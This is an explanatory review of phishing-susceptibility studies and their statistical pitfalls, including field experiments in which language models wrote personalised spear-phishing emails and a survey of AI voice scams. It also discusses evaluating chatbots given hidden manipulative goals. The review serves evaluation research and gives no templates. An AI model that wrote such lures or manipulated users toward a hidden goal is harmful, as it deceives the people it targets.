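At the university, people who clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20.04% of the time, while those who had not clicked did so 9.25% of the time. A gap like this can arise even if clicking has no effect on anyone. Suppose 800 careful people each have a 5% chance of clicking on any email, and 200 careless people each have a 30% chance, whatever they did before. On average, 40 careful people and 60 careless people click on the first email. Of these 100 people, 2 careful and 18 careless ones click on the next email, which is 20%. Of the 900 who did not click on the first, 38 careful and 42 careless people click on the next, which is 8.9%. Both rates are close to the university's.

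To separate the two explanations, Hydari and colleagues made two adjustments. First, they estimated each person's usual tendency to click from information such as their department, their job status and whether they clicked on the first email they received. They then tested whether a recent click predicts the next one any better than this tendency does. The second adjustment accounts for the person's changing record of clicks and reports, which affects both whether they click now and whether they click later. It gives more weight to clicks that were surprising given that record and less to predictable ones. In the reweighted data, people who clicked have similar records to people who didn't, so the comparison is fairer.

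| Adjustment | Estimated effect of a click on the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Neither | +11.6 points |
| Changing record only | +9.8 points |
| Usual tendency only | +1.4 points |
| Both | +7.1 points |

Hydari and colleagues treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the plausible lower and upper bounds. They prefer the 7.1-point estimate, which includes both adjustments, but call it an upper bound because it probably still reflects some stable differences between people. They also conclude that such differences explain most repeat clicking, rather than the effect of an earlier click. This is true near the lower bound, but at the upper bound the earlier click would account for about 60% of the unadjusted effect (7.1 of 11.6 points), so the data do not settle the question.

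A simpler method, which compares each person only with their own average, gives a badly wrong answer. It makes a click appear to lower the chance of another click on the next email by 8.8 percentage points, as if the training worked very well. This happens because each person has only a few emails. If someone clicked on two out of ten, then after one of those clicks only one click remains among the other nine emails, or 11%. After an email they ignored, two clicks remain among the other nine, or 22%. Clicks therefore seem to be followed by improvement even if the person clicks at random.

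The effect was stronger when the next email resembled the last. Hydari and colleagues recorded whether each email used authority, urgency, money, curiosity or a reference to the university's own affairs. They measured overlap as the number of these features two emails shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. An earlier click raised the chance of clicking again by 4.1 percentage points when the emails had no overlap and by 11.1 points when their features were identical. One explanation is that a familiar kind of message sets off the same quick response as before. But part of the pattern may arise because some people were always vulnerable to one kind of email, since the adjustments cover a person's general tendency to click but not a weakness for particular lures.

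Hydari and colleagues suggest that one click makes another more likely because people see only a friendly page and learn that clicking is safe. Consistent with this, people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten. The effect nearly vanished when the page explained how the email had played on the reader's emotions and urged them to report such emails. However, everyone who clicked in a given campaign saw the same page, so the page's effect is hard to separate from the email's.

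Even people with a low risk of clicking on any one email are likely to click eventually. In *Phishing in Organizations*, staff clicked on 5.7% of the emails, but 32% of staff clicked at least once in 15 months. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, about 37% would have done so. At UC San Diego Health, 56% of staff clicked at least once, compared with about 64% expected if the risk had been equal. Repeat clickers account for some of the clicks, but they are a minority of the people who clicked at least once.

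### Talk between colleagues, turnover and suspicion

People randomly assigned to different groups can still talk to each other. Suppose a trained nurse recognises a fake email and warns an untrained colleague. Neither clicks, so the results show no difference between them, although the training prevented two clicks. Researchers call this spillover. Tóth and colleagues split staff into 30 groups partly to make such warnings less likely. At the Swiss company, fewer than a tenth of all employees took part, and none of the 25 people interviewed mentioned discussing the tests. Click rates fell slightly from one fortnight to the next, which could mean that employees told each other about the tests or that the reminders worked. Assigning whole teams to the same condition would reduce spillover, but it requires many teams.

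Staff turnover can also affect the results. In the study by Tóth and colleagues, new employees made up less than 10% of staff during hiring periods but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing attempts, so they were at least three times as likely as other staff to fall for an email. A company that hires many people in January and few in December will probably see its click rate fall, regardless of its training. The records that Hydari and colleagues used also have gaps, since half of the staff received 11 or fewer of the 17 emails. Comparing only people who were present throughout avoids this problem, but those who stay for years may differ from those who leave.

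Repeated tests may also make people suspicious of all their email. Click rates don't measure this, since an employee who ignores every message gets a perfect score. In *Phishing in Organizations*, staff reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise, and about half of these were harmless. But participants reported about 0.2 such emails each, compared with about 0.6 among 6,300 colleagues outside the experiment who had the same report button. The comparison is weak because the two groups may have had different jobs, but it gives no sign that eight tests made people suspicious of everything. The staff kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months.

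People who are tested repeatedly may start to treat suspicious emails as harmless tests. One person interviewed for *Content, Nudges and Incentives* believed they had never received a real phishing email at work, only tests. Participants can also learn to recognise the experiment. In *Phishing in Organizations*, some staff saw a warning above each fake email, and these warnings cut clicks by about two thirds. The company did not put the warnings on real suspicious emails, so some people may have learned that a warning meant a test.

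### Repeated testing in AI evaluations

AI evaluators often recruit participants through paid online panels, whose members can join many studies. Someone who learned in a debriefing that a friendly chatbot had a hidden goal may look for one in the next study. A thorough debriefing, like the compulsory quiz that Akbulut and colleagues used, probably makes this more likely. Evaluators still owe participants an explanation, but they can exclude people who have taken part in similar studies or report newcomers' results separately.

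Researchers who test the same people repeatedly may mistake a change in the participants for a change in the model. Suppose version 1 of a model persuades 30% of a panel in January, and version 2 persuades 24% of the same people in June. Version 2 looks less persuasive, but the panel has become more wary, and version 1 would now persuade only 20%. The developer can find out that version 2 is more persuasive by testing both versions in June and randomly assigning each participant to one of them.

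The same problem can arise within a single session. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants answered ten quiz questions while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Human persuaders were about as successful at the end as at the start (p = 0.927), whereas the AI persuader became less successful. The researchers examined whether the AI's repeated wording might partly explain the decline. An average over all ten questions would understate how persuasive the model is at first and overstate how persuasive it is after long use. Evaluators should therefore report the first conversation separately and randomise the order of the tasks.

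Several conversations with one person also provide less information than the same number with different people. If each person has m conversations with the same model, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the evaluator should divide the number of conversations by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If each person has five conversations and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so 1,000 conversations with 200 people are about as informative as one conversation each with 455 people. An evaluator who ignores this will report too narrow a margin of error.

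Participants also drop out of long sessions. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which people or OpenAI's o3 model tried to influence a participant's choice of policy. The researchers planned five rounds per person, but dropouts and trouble matching partners reduced the average to 2.7. They also excluded 182 rounds in which the participant's first choice was not the policy that suited them best. Participants made that choice before any persuasion, so excluding these rounds shouldn't favour either kind of persuader. The researchers excluded another 47 unfinished rounds, which could bias the result if one kind of persuader drove more people away.

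Repeated contact also matters for estimating harm. In the company studied in *Phishing in Organizations*, about 6% of recipients fell for each email, but 32% of staff fell for at least one of eight. A model that persuades 6% of people in one conversation might persuade a third of its regular users over time, or far fewer if users grow wary or the same few people are persuaded each time. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people through several conversations.

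Evaluators also need to contact participants again after the study, because a change of opinion may disappear within days or last much longer. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which a three-round conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 21%, and the reduction was still present weeks later. A follow-up should compare people who talked to the persuasive model with a control group and report how many from each group came back.

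Testing participants again later can also show whether the study left them more vulnerable. Hydari and colleagues' estimates suggest that staff who clicked on a simulated phishing email and then saw a training page became easier to fool, so deceiving participants and then telling them about it may not protect them. An evaluator could test this by inviting participants back a few weeks later to talk to a different model, and comparing them with people whose first conversation was an ordinary one.

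## Judgement tasks in the laboratory and the effect of base rates

In a study of ageing and online fraud, *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024), volunteers judged 40 emails in about ten minutes. Employees in *Phishing in Organizations* received eight fake emails in 15 months, and at that pace 40 would take more than six years. Laboratory tasks can also include genuine emails, which show whether people who avoid phishing can recognise it or just distrust most of their mail. However, the volunteers know they are in a study and lose nothing by choosing badly.

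### Sensitivity and suspicion

People make many mistakes in these tasks. *Email fraud* reports an average accuracy of 68%, and none of its participants answered every question correctly. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people trusted too many phishing emails or distrusted too many genuine ones. Researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to any task where people must distinguish a signal from noise.

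The theory needs two figures. The hit rate, H, is the share of phishing emails that a person calls phishing. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine emails that the same person calls phishing. The theory assumes that every email arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the person calls it phishing when the suspicion passes a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of email, and the two curves are equally wide, the distance between their centres is

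d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The distance d′ is the person's sensitivity, and a d′ of 0 means that they cannot tell the two kinds apart. Their response bias depends on where they put the threshold. A common measure of it is

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

which is positive for people who are slow to call an email phishing and negative for people who are quick to do so.

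Suppose a hospital administrator judges 100 phishing emails and 100 genuine ones. She catches 50 of the phishing emails and wrongly flags 16 of the genuine ones, so d′ is 1 and c is 0.5. The security team then warns her about a wave of attacks, and she judges another 100 of each. She catches 84 phishing emails and wrongly flags 50 genuine ones. Her c has fallen to −0.5 because the warning made her more suspicious, but her d′ is still 1 and she is still right 67% of the time, so she is no better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones.

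If the security team tracked only the click rate, it would see the administrator's misses fall from 50 to 16 and think the warning had worked, without knowing that she was ignoring or reporting half of her real mail.

AI developers could make the same mistake with a notice telling users that a chatbot may be wrong. If they test only how often people accept bad advice, the notice may look effective even if it also makes people reject good advice. An evaluator can check for this by having the model give good advice to some participants and bad advice to others, and reporting both acceptance rates.

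### Knowing that the study is about phishing

In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people managed 50 emails in a role play. The researchers told only half of them that the study was about recognising phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide. They were better at telling phishing from real mail, unlike the administrator in the example, and the researchers found no shift in bias that could explain the result.

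Priming is hard to correct for because knowing the purpose of the study raised sensitivity here. A researcher could rely on d′, which separates sensitivity from bias, if priming only made people more suspicious. But a d′ from a task that openly asks about phishing is probably higher than the same people's d′ would be on an ordinary working day. *The design of phishing studies*, which reports on the same 117 people, concludes that priming limits how far such studies generalise.

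*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, 2016) found that it made little difference whether participants knew what share of the emails were phishing. The two findings are compatible, because all of Canfield's participants already knew the task involved phishing. *Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) describes the set-up, in which participants saw a cartoon about how to spot phishing and then checked the inbox of an invented employee called Kelly Harmon. One email was an attention check that asked readers to mark it as not phishing, but so many people found it suspicious that the researchers dropped it from the analysis.

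Canfield also compared asking participants "Is this a phishing e-mail?" with asking what they would do with the email, with options such as clicking the link, replying, deleting it or reporting it as spam. People performed differently on the two questions. Someone may delete an email they believe is genuine because it doesn't concern them, or reply to a doubtful one to find out more. Role play adds another difficulty, because a volunteer playing Kelly Harmon can't know whether Harmon was expecting an invoice. Greene and colleagues had found that staff at NIST relied on this kind of knowledge.

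Most AI persuasion studies avoid the strongest form of priming by not telling participants the purpose, but some participants will still guess it. An evaluator could measure the effect of suspicion by telling a random half of the participants that the model may have a hidden goal. If the model is far less persuasive in that half, its effect on unsuspecting users may be larger than the effect measured in a study with many suspicious participants.

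### When phishing is rare

Laboratory tasks contain far more phishing than real inboxes do. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, 20 of the 40 emails were phishing, which is typical. *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)* (Hakim, Ebner and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that 1 in 392 real emails is phishing, although the share in any one inbox depends on its filters. The table shows how this difference affects the hospital administrator's alarms if her hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

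| Share of emails that are phishing | False share of alarms before the warning | False share of alarms after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 37% |
| 20% | 56% | 70% |
| 1 in 392 | 99.2% | 99.6% |

In the bottom row, 100 of every 39,200 emails are phishing. Before the warning, she catches 50 of those and flags 16% of the other 39,100, which makes 6,256 false alarms. About one in 126 of her alarms is real.

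If she receives 40 emails a day, she will see a phishing email about every ten days but wrongly flag six genuine emails every day. Nobody could work like this for long, so she will probably raise her threshold for flagging an email. To get down to one false alarm a day, she needs a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. With a d′ of 1, this lowers her hit rate from 50% to 17%. She now misses five out of six phishing emails, even though she is as good as before at telling them from genuine ones.

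Research on airport security supports this explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people searched X-ray images of bags. People had fewer hits and fewer false alarms when about 2% of the bags contained a target than when 50% did, as they would with a higher threshold. They also decided faster that a bag was safe and looked at fewer of the objects in it, so some of the misses came from less thorough searching.

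Sawyer and Hancock tested the same effect with email. Their participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. However, the security company Kaspersky points out that the experiment had just 33 participants, all students. Each student in the 1% condition faced three attacks, so if the three groups were equal in size, the result for that condition rests on about 33 attacks.

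Sawyer and Hancock call this a paradox, because better filters make the remaining attacks more likely to succeed. The filters can still be well worth having. If a filter cuts phishing emails from 50 to 10 and their success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, successful attacks fall from five to two.

Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on sets of emails in which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing, and tested them before and after on sets in which 20% were. *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that more frequent phishing during training increased people's sensitivity to it and also affected their response bias. A laboratory task in which half the emails are phishing may similarly make participants more alert by the end than at the start.

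In an AI evaluation, half of the participants may talk to a model with a hidden goal. An ordinary user may have had hundreds of helpful conversations with a chatbot and never a manipulative one, so they have little reason to look out for manipulation. Participants may therefore resist manipulation better than the public would. To test this, an evaluator could give people several honest conversations before a manipulative one, and compare them with people who talk to the manipulative model first.

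### Comparing laboratory ratings with real clicks

Hakim and colleagues designed the Phishing Email Suspicion Test to find out whether ratings in the laboratory are related to behaviour outside the laboratory. They asked 97 students to rate 160 emails, half of them phishing, from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". The students classified 62% of the emails correctly.

Some of the phishing emails came from a pool of 84 that the team had already used in a field experiment with different people. The 158 people in that experiment installed a browser plugin, which they believed was for tracking their internet use, and received one fake phishing email a day for 21 days. The plugin recorded whether they clicked. Hakim and colleagues compared each email's suspicion rating in the laboratory with its click rate in the field. Emails rated less suspicious had tended to get more clicks, but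 the correlation was weak (Spearman's ρ = −0.22, p = 0.048).

A correlation of this size is not much help in choosing between two emails. If both measures follow a bell curve, the less suspicious email of a random pair will have the higher click rate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true correlation may be stronger, because each email went to only about 40 people in the field. An email that 5% of recipients would click on has a 13% chance of getting no clicks in a group of 40, and 40 of the 84 emails got none. But with only 84 emails, the true correlation could also be close to zero.

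Pehlivanoglu and colleagues compared laboratory and field results across people instead of across emails. They sent 182 adults, aged 18 to 90, two fake phishing emails a day for 30 days, and later gave the same people the ten-minute task. Those with a lower d′ in the laboratory were more likely to fall for the emails at home (r = −0.21, p = 0.006). The correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, and some of it may come from age, since older participants did worse on both tests. The field score was also crude. It gave one point each for ever opening an email, ever clicking a link and ever submitting information, so someone who clicked once scored the same as someone who clicked 20 times.

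In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) gave a judgement task to 98 people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. Scores on the task were related to participants' reports of their own security habits, but not to whether their computers had malicious software or had visited malicious sites. This is weak evidence against the task, because the sample was small and malicious software can arrive in many ways unrelated to email. *Better Beware* used the same people's answers and looked at how confident they had been in each one. Those whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files. With several measures and outcomes to compare, one positive result could be due to chance.

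An AI evaluator who checks one questionnaire against another faces the same risk. If people who rate a chatbot's argument as persuasive also say they would follow its advice, both answers may reflect a general liking for the chatbot. Neither answer measures whether they followed the advice.

### What people say they would do

Some studies do not measure behaviour at all. *Predicting User Susceptibility to Phishing Based on Multidimensional Features* describes 609 of its 1,105 volunteers (55%) as "successfully attacked" based only on their answers to a questionnaire that asked whether they would click.

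A much larger survey in 2026 used the same kind of question to study voice phishing, in which the criminal telephones the victim. The researchers recruited 4,100 US adults and tested six AI voice systems alongside human voices. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one scam call. The callers pretended to be from MasterCard or Gmail, asked for a donation, or described a relative in trouble. Averaged over the AI calls, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The highest figure was 36.1%, for a cloned voice impersonating the listener's sister.

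These percentages combine people who answered "yes" with people who answered "unsure". Suppose 60 out of 1,000 people say yes and 105 say they are unsure. The survey would report 16.5%, although only 6% said they would comply. If half of the unsure people complied, the rate would be about 11%. "Unsure" may also describe someone who would hang up and ring their sister to check, as a security trainer would want. Reporting the two answers separately would let readers make their own assumption about how many unsure people would comply.

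Even a firm "yes" was hypothetical, because nobody in the survey could lose any money. The survey could therefore underestimate or overestimate how many people would comply with a real call. People who are calm and expect a question about scams may think they would refuse, and then panic when a real call comes. A recording also can't answer questions or keep up the pressure, and the participants had to imagine that a stranger's voice was their sister's. The survey could overestimate compliance because saying yes takes no effort, while a real victim has to find a card or go to a bank and has time to reconsider.

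The errors may also differ between scenarios, because saying you would help your sister or give to charity is flattering, while saying you would read your card number to a stranger is embarrassing. In the survey, the odds of a "yes" or "unsure" answer were 5.3 times as high for the sister call as for the MasterCard call, and some of that gap may reflect how people like to see themselves. Comparisons between voices reading the same script are more reliable, because this bias should affect each voice about equally.

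Survey participants also judged whether the caller was a human or an AI. In the voice conditions, they recognised AI callers 70.3% of the time but human callers only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. If the remaining participants all judged the human callers to be AI, the false-alarm rate was between 54% and 76%, and d′ was between about 0.4 and −0.2. The high recognition rate for AI callers therefore came mostly from a readiness to call any voice artificial.

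*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) studies the same ability with a more controlled design, in which human and AI voices deliver identical scam scripts. Yet recognising an AI voice may offer little protection. In the survey, the strongest predictor of whether people said they would comply was how persuasive they found the caller, regardless of whether they thought the caller was human. One weakness of this finding is that each person gave both answers after hearing the same recording.

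The researchers estimated that some of the AI systems would earn a criminal $1 to $3 an hour, while a human caller on US wages would lose $27. Such a small profit could disappear if real people complied somewhat less often than survey participants say they would.

### Ratings of AI-written spear phishing

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) asked 70 people in the United States to rate how suspicious emails were on a scale from 1 to 5. Half saw three spear-phishing emails that language models had written using facts from people's social media posts, and the other half saw three real phishing emails. Everyone also saw two harmless office emails.

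| Group | Phishing emails | Harmless emails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw AI-written phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| Saw real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 | +1.61 |

The people who saw the AI-written emails found them slightly less suspicious than genuine mail. The difference between the AI-written phishing emails and those written by criminals is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that AI writes better ones. The criminals' emails came from a database of reported phishing, so somebody had already recognised them. The AI-written emails contained personal details, which human writers can also add. A fairer comparison would give a human writer the same facts and task.

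The harmless emails are also an odd comparison. They came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and office emails between strangers can easily look suspicious without context. Their average score of 3.11 is above the middle of the scale. The AI-written emails might have stood out more against mail from the raters' own inboxes.

None of the raters was the person an email was written for. They found emails that seemed more personal less suspicious (ρ = −0.49), but they could not check whether the details were true. A real target would notice a wrong detail at once, and might be persuaded by a correct one that meant nothing to the raters. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their results measure how plausible the emails look to a neutral reader, rather than how often an attack would succeed. They also used models that were old by 2026,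 such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, so the ratings are weak evidence of what current models can write.

The preceding email can also affect a rating. In the Phishing Email Suspicion Test, an email seemed less suspicious when it followed a very suspicious one, and people also tended to repeat their previous rating. A subtle AI-written email will therefore look safer after a crude scam than it would on its own. Both studies randomised the order, which stops this from favouring particular emails but doesn't remove the effect of including crude scams in the set.

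Developers can use such ratings to choose which messages to study further, or to compare two models over many messages, where errors in individual ratings partly cancel out. They should not report that a model would deceive 30% of people because 30% of raters said they would comply. They could also ask raters to judge a few messages whose click rates in the field are already known. If the raters can't put those messages in roughly the right order, there is little reason to trust their ranking of the new ones.

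## Field experiments with phishing emails written by AI

In two studies published in 2026, researchers had AI models write spear-phishing emails and sent them to real inboxes. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues report that 54% of recipients clicked. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues report that 10% did. The two teams used different models, tested different people and told them different things beforehand, so neither figure is a general click rate for AI phishing.

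### 101 recruits who expected marketing emails

For their 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues recruited people through flyers on and around university campuses and through university email lists, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The 101 people who signed up gave their affiliation and field of work, and were told to expect "targeted marketing emails" based on this information. The researchers did not tell them about the phishing or the recording of clicks until afterwards. The university's ethics board accepted this concealment as necessary for a valid result.

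The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The control group got an adapted spam email about a research workshop. The second group got an email that the researchers wrote themselves, using published guidance on persuasion. For the third group, an AI system looked up public information about each person and wrote an individual email with no human help. The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but the researchers could correct them before sending. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

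| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The intervals are wide because the groups are small. They come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. If a share p of n people click, the interval is

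[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the AI group, p is 0.538 and n is 26, which gives 0.534 ± 0.179.

The experiment is good evidence that the AI emails did better than the adapted spam, with a difference of 42 percentage points and an interval of roughly 20 to 65. It is much weaker evidence that AI matched the human experts. The two click rates are almost the same, but the interval for the difference runs from 28 points worse for the AI to 27 points better. Heiding and colleagues had planned for about 100 participants because they expected a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 54% and 44%, they would have needed about 390 people in each group. An evaluator who wants to show that a model is no more persuasive than a human needs a sample of about that size, because a small study will often find no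 significant difference even when there is one.

The human emails were also a modest baseline. All 24 people in the expert group received the same text, an invitation to join a research project that covered many fields, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. Heiding and colleagues expected the shared email to do worse with a more varied audience.

A formatting mistake also made the comparison less reliable. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over the rest of the text instead of covering a few words. Eight of those 11 people (73%) clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. This difference may be due to chance, but if the mistake did attract clicks, a correctly formatted expert email would have had a lower click rate than the AI emails.

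Unlike the AI emails, the control email was written by a human, contained few personal details and advertised a paid workshop, so the 42-point gap combines the effects of the writer, the personal details and the offer. In later comments, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Personal details probably account for part of the gap, though people's explanations of their own clicks are not always accurate.

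### 7,741 university staff who had been warned

Czybik and colleagues built their experiment into the regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. All 7,741 staff took part and nobody could opt out. A week before the first test email, the university told them that an exercise was coming and sent links to training material. It asked them to delete suspicious emails without clicking any links in them, but did not say when the test emails would arrive.

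The researchers searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. Of these, 3,310 received a personalised email written by AI and 100 received one written by a human. Everyone else got one of two generic emails. A human wrote one, about resetting a password for the university's file-sharing service. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the other, an invitation to a survey about communication within the university.

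The researchers generated the personalised AI emails with small models on their own hardware, because the university's privacy rules required it and because they wanted to imitate a criminal who avoids commercial AI services. The reported click rates were 24.2% for personalised human emails, 10.0% for personalised AI emails, 4.1% for the generic human email and 3.7% for the generic AI email.

This human comparison is fairer than the one in the smaller study. A senior researcher with phishing experience spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing to them, using the same public information and invented senders as the AI. Of the 99 people whose emails arrived, 24 clicked, which gives an interval of 17% to 34%. The interval for the AI emails is 9.4% to 11.5%, so the human clearly did better than these small models. But only one person wrote the human emails, and another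 expert might have done better or worse.

Czybik and colleagues estimated that each AI email cost about three cents, while the human spent seven minutes on each of theirs. A criminal could therefore still deceive more people with the weaker AI emails by sending many more of them.

### Whether personalisation almost tripled the click rate

Czybik and colleagues write in their abstract that AI spear phishing "almost triples the click rate compared to generic phishing strategies". *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from their institute, BIFOLD, gives the factor as three in its introduction and 2.4 further down. All these figures compare the 10.0% with the overall results for generic emails.

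That comparison mixes different groups of staff. The personalised emails went only to people with public information, since there was nothing to personalise for the others. About 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. Staff who don't appear on any web page may rarely use their university account, and would then click less on any email. The researchers anticipated this problem and randomly chose 600 people with public information to receive the generic emails instead. An appendix gives their results, which allow a fairer comparison:

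| Email | Clicks among all recipients | Clicks among staff with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, AI | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Personalised, human | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |
| Generic, AI | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) |
| Generic, human | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |

Among staff with public information about them, the personalised AI emails got about 1.5 times as many clicks per delivered email as the generic AI email, and 2.1 times as many as the generic human one. Compared with the two generic emails combined, the factor is 1.8, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.5. The personalised emails therefore probably worked better, but "almost triples" overstates the difference.

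The table gives 10.4% for the personalised emails where the paper reports 10.0%, because the paper divided the 330 clicks by the 3,310 emails sent. For the generic emails, it divided by the number delivered. This inconsistency slightly understates the advantage of the personalised emails, while the comparison between different groups of people exaggerates it.

Even the factor of 1.8 may not be due to personal details. The personalised emails were mostly about academic life, such as conference invitations and offers to collaborate, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. A conference invitation with no personal details might also have got more clicks than either generic email. The researchers would have needed a third generic email, with the same kinds of topics and the same senders as the personalised ones, to isolate the effect of personalisation.

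The results also varied with how much the models had found out about each recipient. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients into three groups by the length of their AI-written profiles. The click rate for personalised emails was 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones. People with long profiles clicked on the generic emails 5.5% of the time (10 of 183), so personalisation made little difference to them. The researchers suggest that the models paraphrased more when they had more material, which made the emails less concrete. But the typical email repeated 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. People with long profiles may also be senior academics who receive such invitations every week and have learned to ignore them.

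AI evaluators could make the same mistake when they test a chatbot that remembers its users. Suppose the chatbot persuades 12% of long-standing users, about whom it has stored facts, and 6% of new users. The stored facts may have doubled its success rate, or long-standing users may trust it more. The developer can separate these explanations by switching off the memory for a random half of the long-standing users.

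### Why one study found 54% and the other 10%

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 paid volunteers with university links | 7,741 staff in compulsory training |
| What they were told | To expect targeted marketing emails | To expect phishing and delete suspicious emails |
| What the AI knew | Public information, plus the affiliation and field each person had supplied | Public information found through the email address |
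| Main email writer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A version of Phi-4, a much smaller model |
| Human comparison | One email shared by 24 people | 100 individually researched emails |
| Generic comparison | Adapted spam about a workshop | A password reset and a survey |

The volunteers had agreed to receive emails from strangers about their field, so a personalised invitation was roughly what they expected. Some may have clicked because they thought it was part of the study. The university staff had just heard that fake emails were coming. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people who had not been warned clicked more often, so they regard their own click rates as a lower bound.

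People who volunteer for an email study are also more likely to read the emails. Neither team measured how many people opened the emails, only how many clicked, but Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, found that about half the staff at another large university opened their test emails. If the same was true in Braunschweig, about 21% of those who opened the personalised AI email clicked. In the smaller study, 54% of all volunteers clicked, so the rate among those who opened the email was at least that high. Different opening rates could therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

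Click rates on the generic emails help to show how much of the gap between the studies has nothing to do with AI. The AI click rate was 5.2 times as high in the smaller study as in the larger one (53.8% against 10.4%), but the volunteers in the smaller study also clicked on the generic email about twice as often as the comparable university staff did (11.5% against 5.9%). Dividing 5.2 by 2 shows that the ratio of AI to generic click rates was about 2.6 times as high in the smaller study. Better models, more accurate information, more attractive offers and the expectation of marketing emails could all have contributed to this remaining difference.

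These factors are rough because only three people clicked on the control email in the smaller study. The AI emails there did 4.7 times as well as the control, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 14. For the university staff, the factor was 1.8, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.5. The intervals overlap, so the studies may be consistent on how much better AI spear phishing works than generic phishing, despite their very different headline figures.

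The human emails in Braunschweig suggest that a larger advantage is possible. Among staff with public information, they did 4.9 times as well as the generic human email, which is close to the factor of 4.7 for the AI emails in the smaller study. One explanation is that a stronger model can match a skilled human and the small models could not. To test this, researchers would have to send emails from both kinds of model to the same population. They could also leave a random half of the recipients unwarned to measure how much the warning matters and whether it matters more for one model than the other.

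An absolute success rate is therefore of little use to an AI developer without a description of the participants and what they expected. A message's advantage over a matched control is easier to compare between studies, although it can also depend on participants' expectations.

### The same story from two writers

Bethany and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees of a large public university. The university ran such exercises every month and did not ask them for consent to this one. The emails appeared to come from inside the organisation, as they would if a criminal had taken over a colleague's account.

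A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote three emails from identical instructions. The researchers then made small edits to the professional's emails so that each pair matched in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency.

| Story | Clicked on the human's email | Clicked on GPT-4's email |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
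| A job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

Overall, the click rate for GPT-4's emails was 1.2 percentage points higher than for the human's, with an interval from about zero to 2.5 points. This estimate is far more precise than the comparison with human experts in the study of 101 volunteers, where the interval was 55 points wide. The shares of people who then entered data were also close, at 4.8% for the human's emails and 5.4% for GPT-4's.

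The story affected clicks much more than the writer did. The supervisor's request got 4.6 times as many clicks per recipient as the job offer, which is nearly as large as the ratio of 54% to 10%. Earlier field exercises had found the same effect of lure difficulty, and it weakens any comparison in which the AI and human emails use different stories.

GPT-4 did significantly better only with the eclipse email. Each writer produced one email per story, so this result may reflect a lucky phrase rather than a general advantage in writing topical messages. The researchers also edited only the human's text, to match the AI's, which may have hidden a difference. Both writers had to use a given story, so the experiment could not show which would have chosen a better one.

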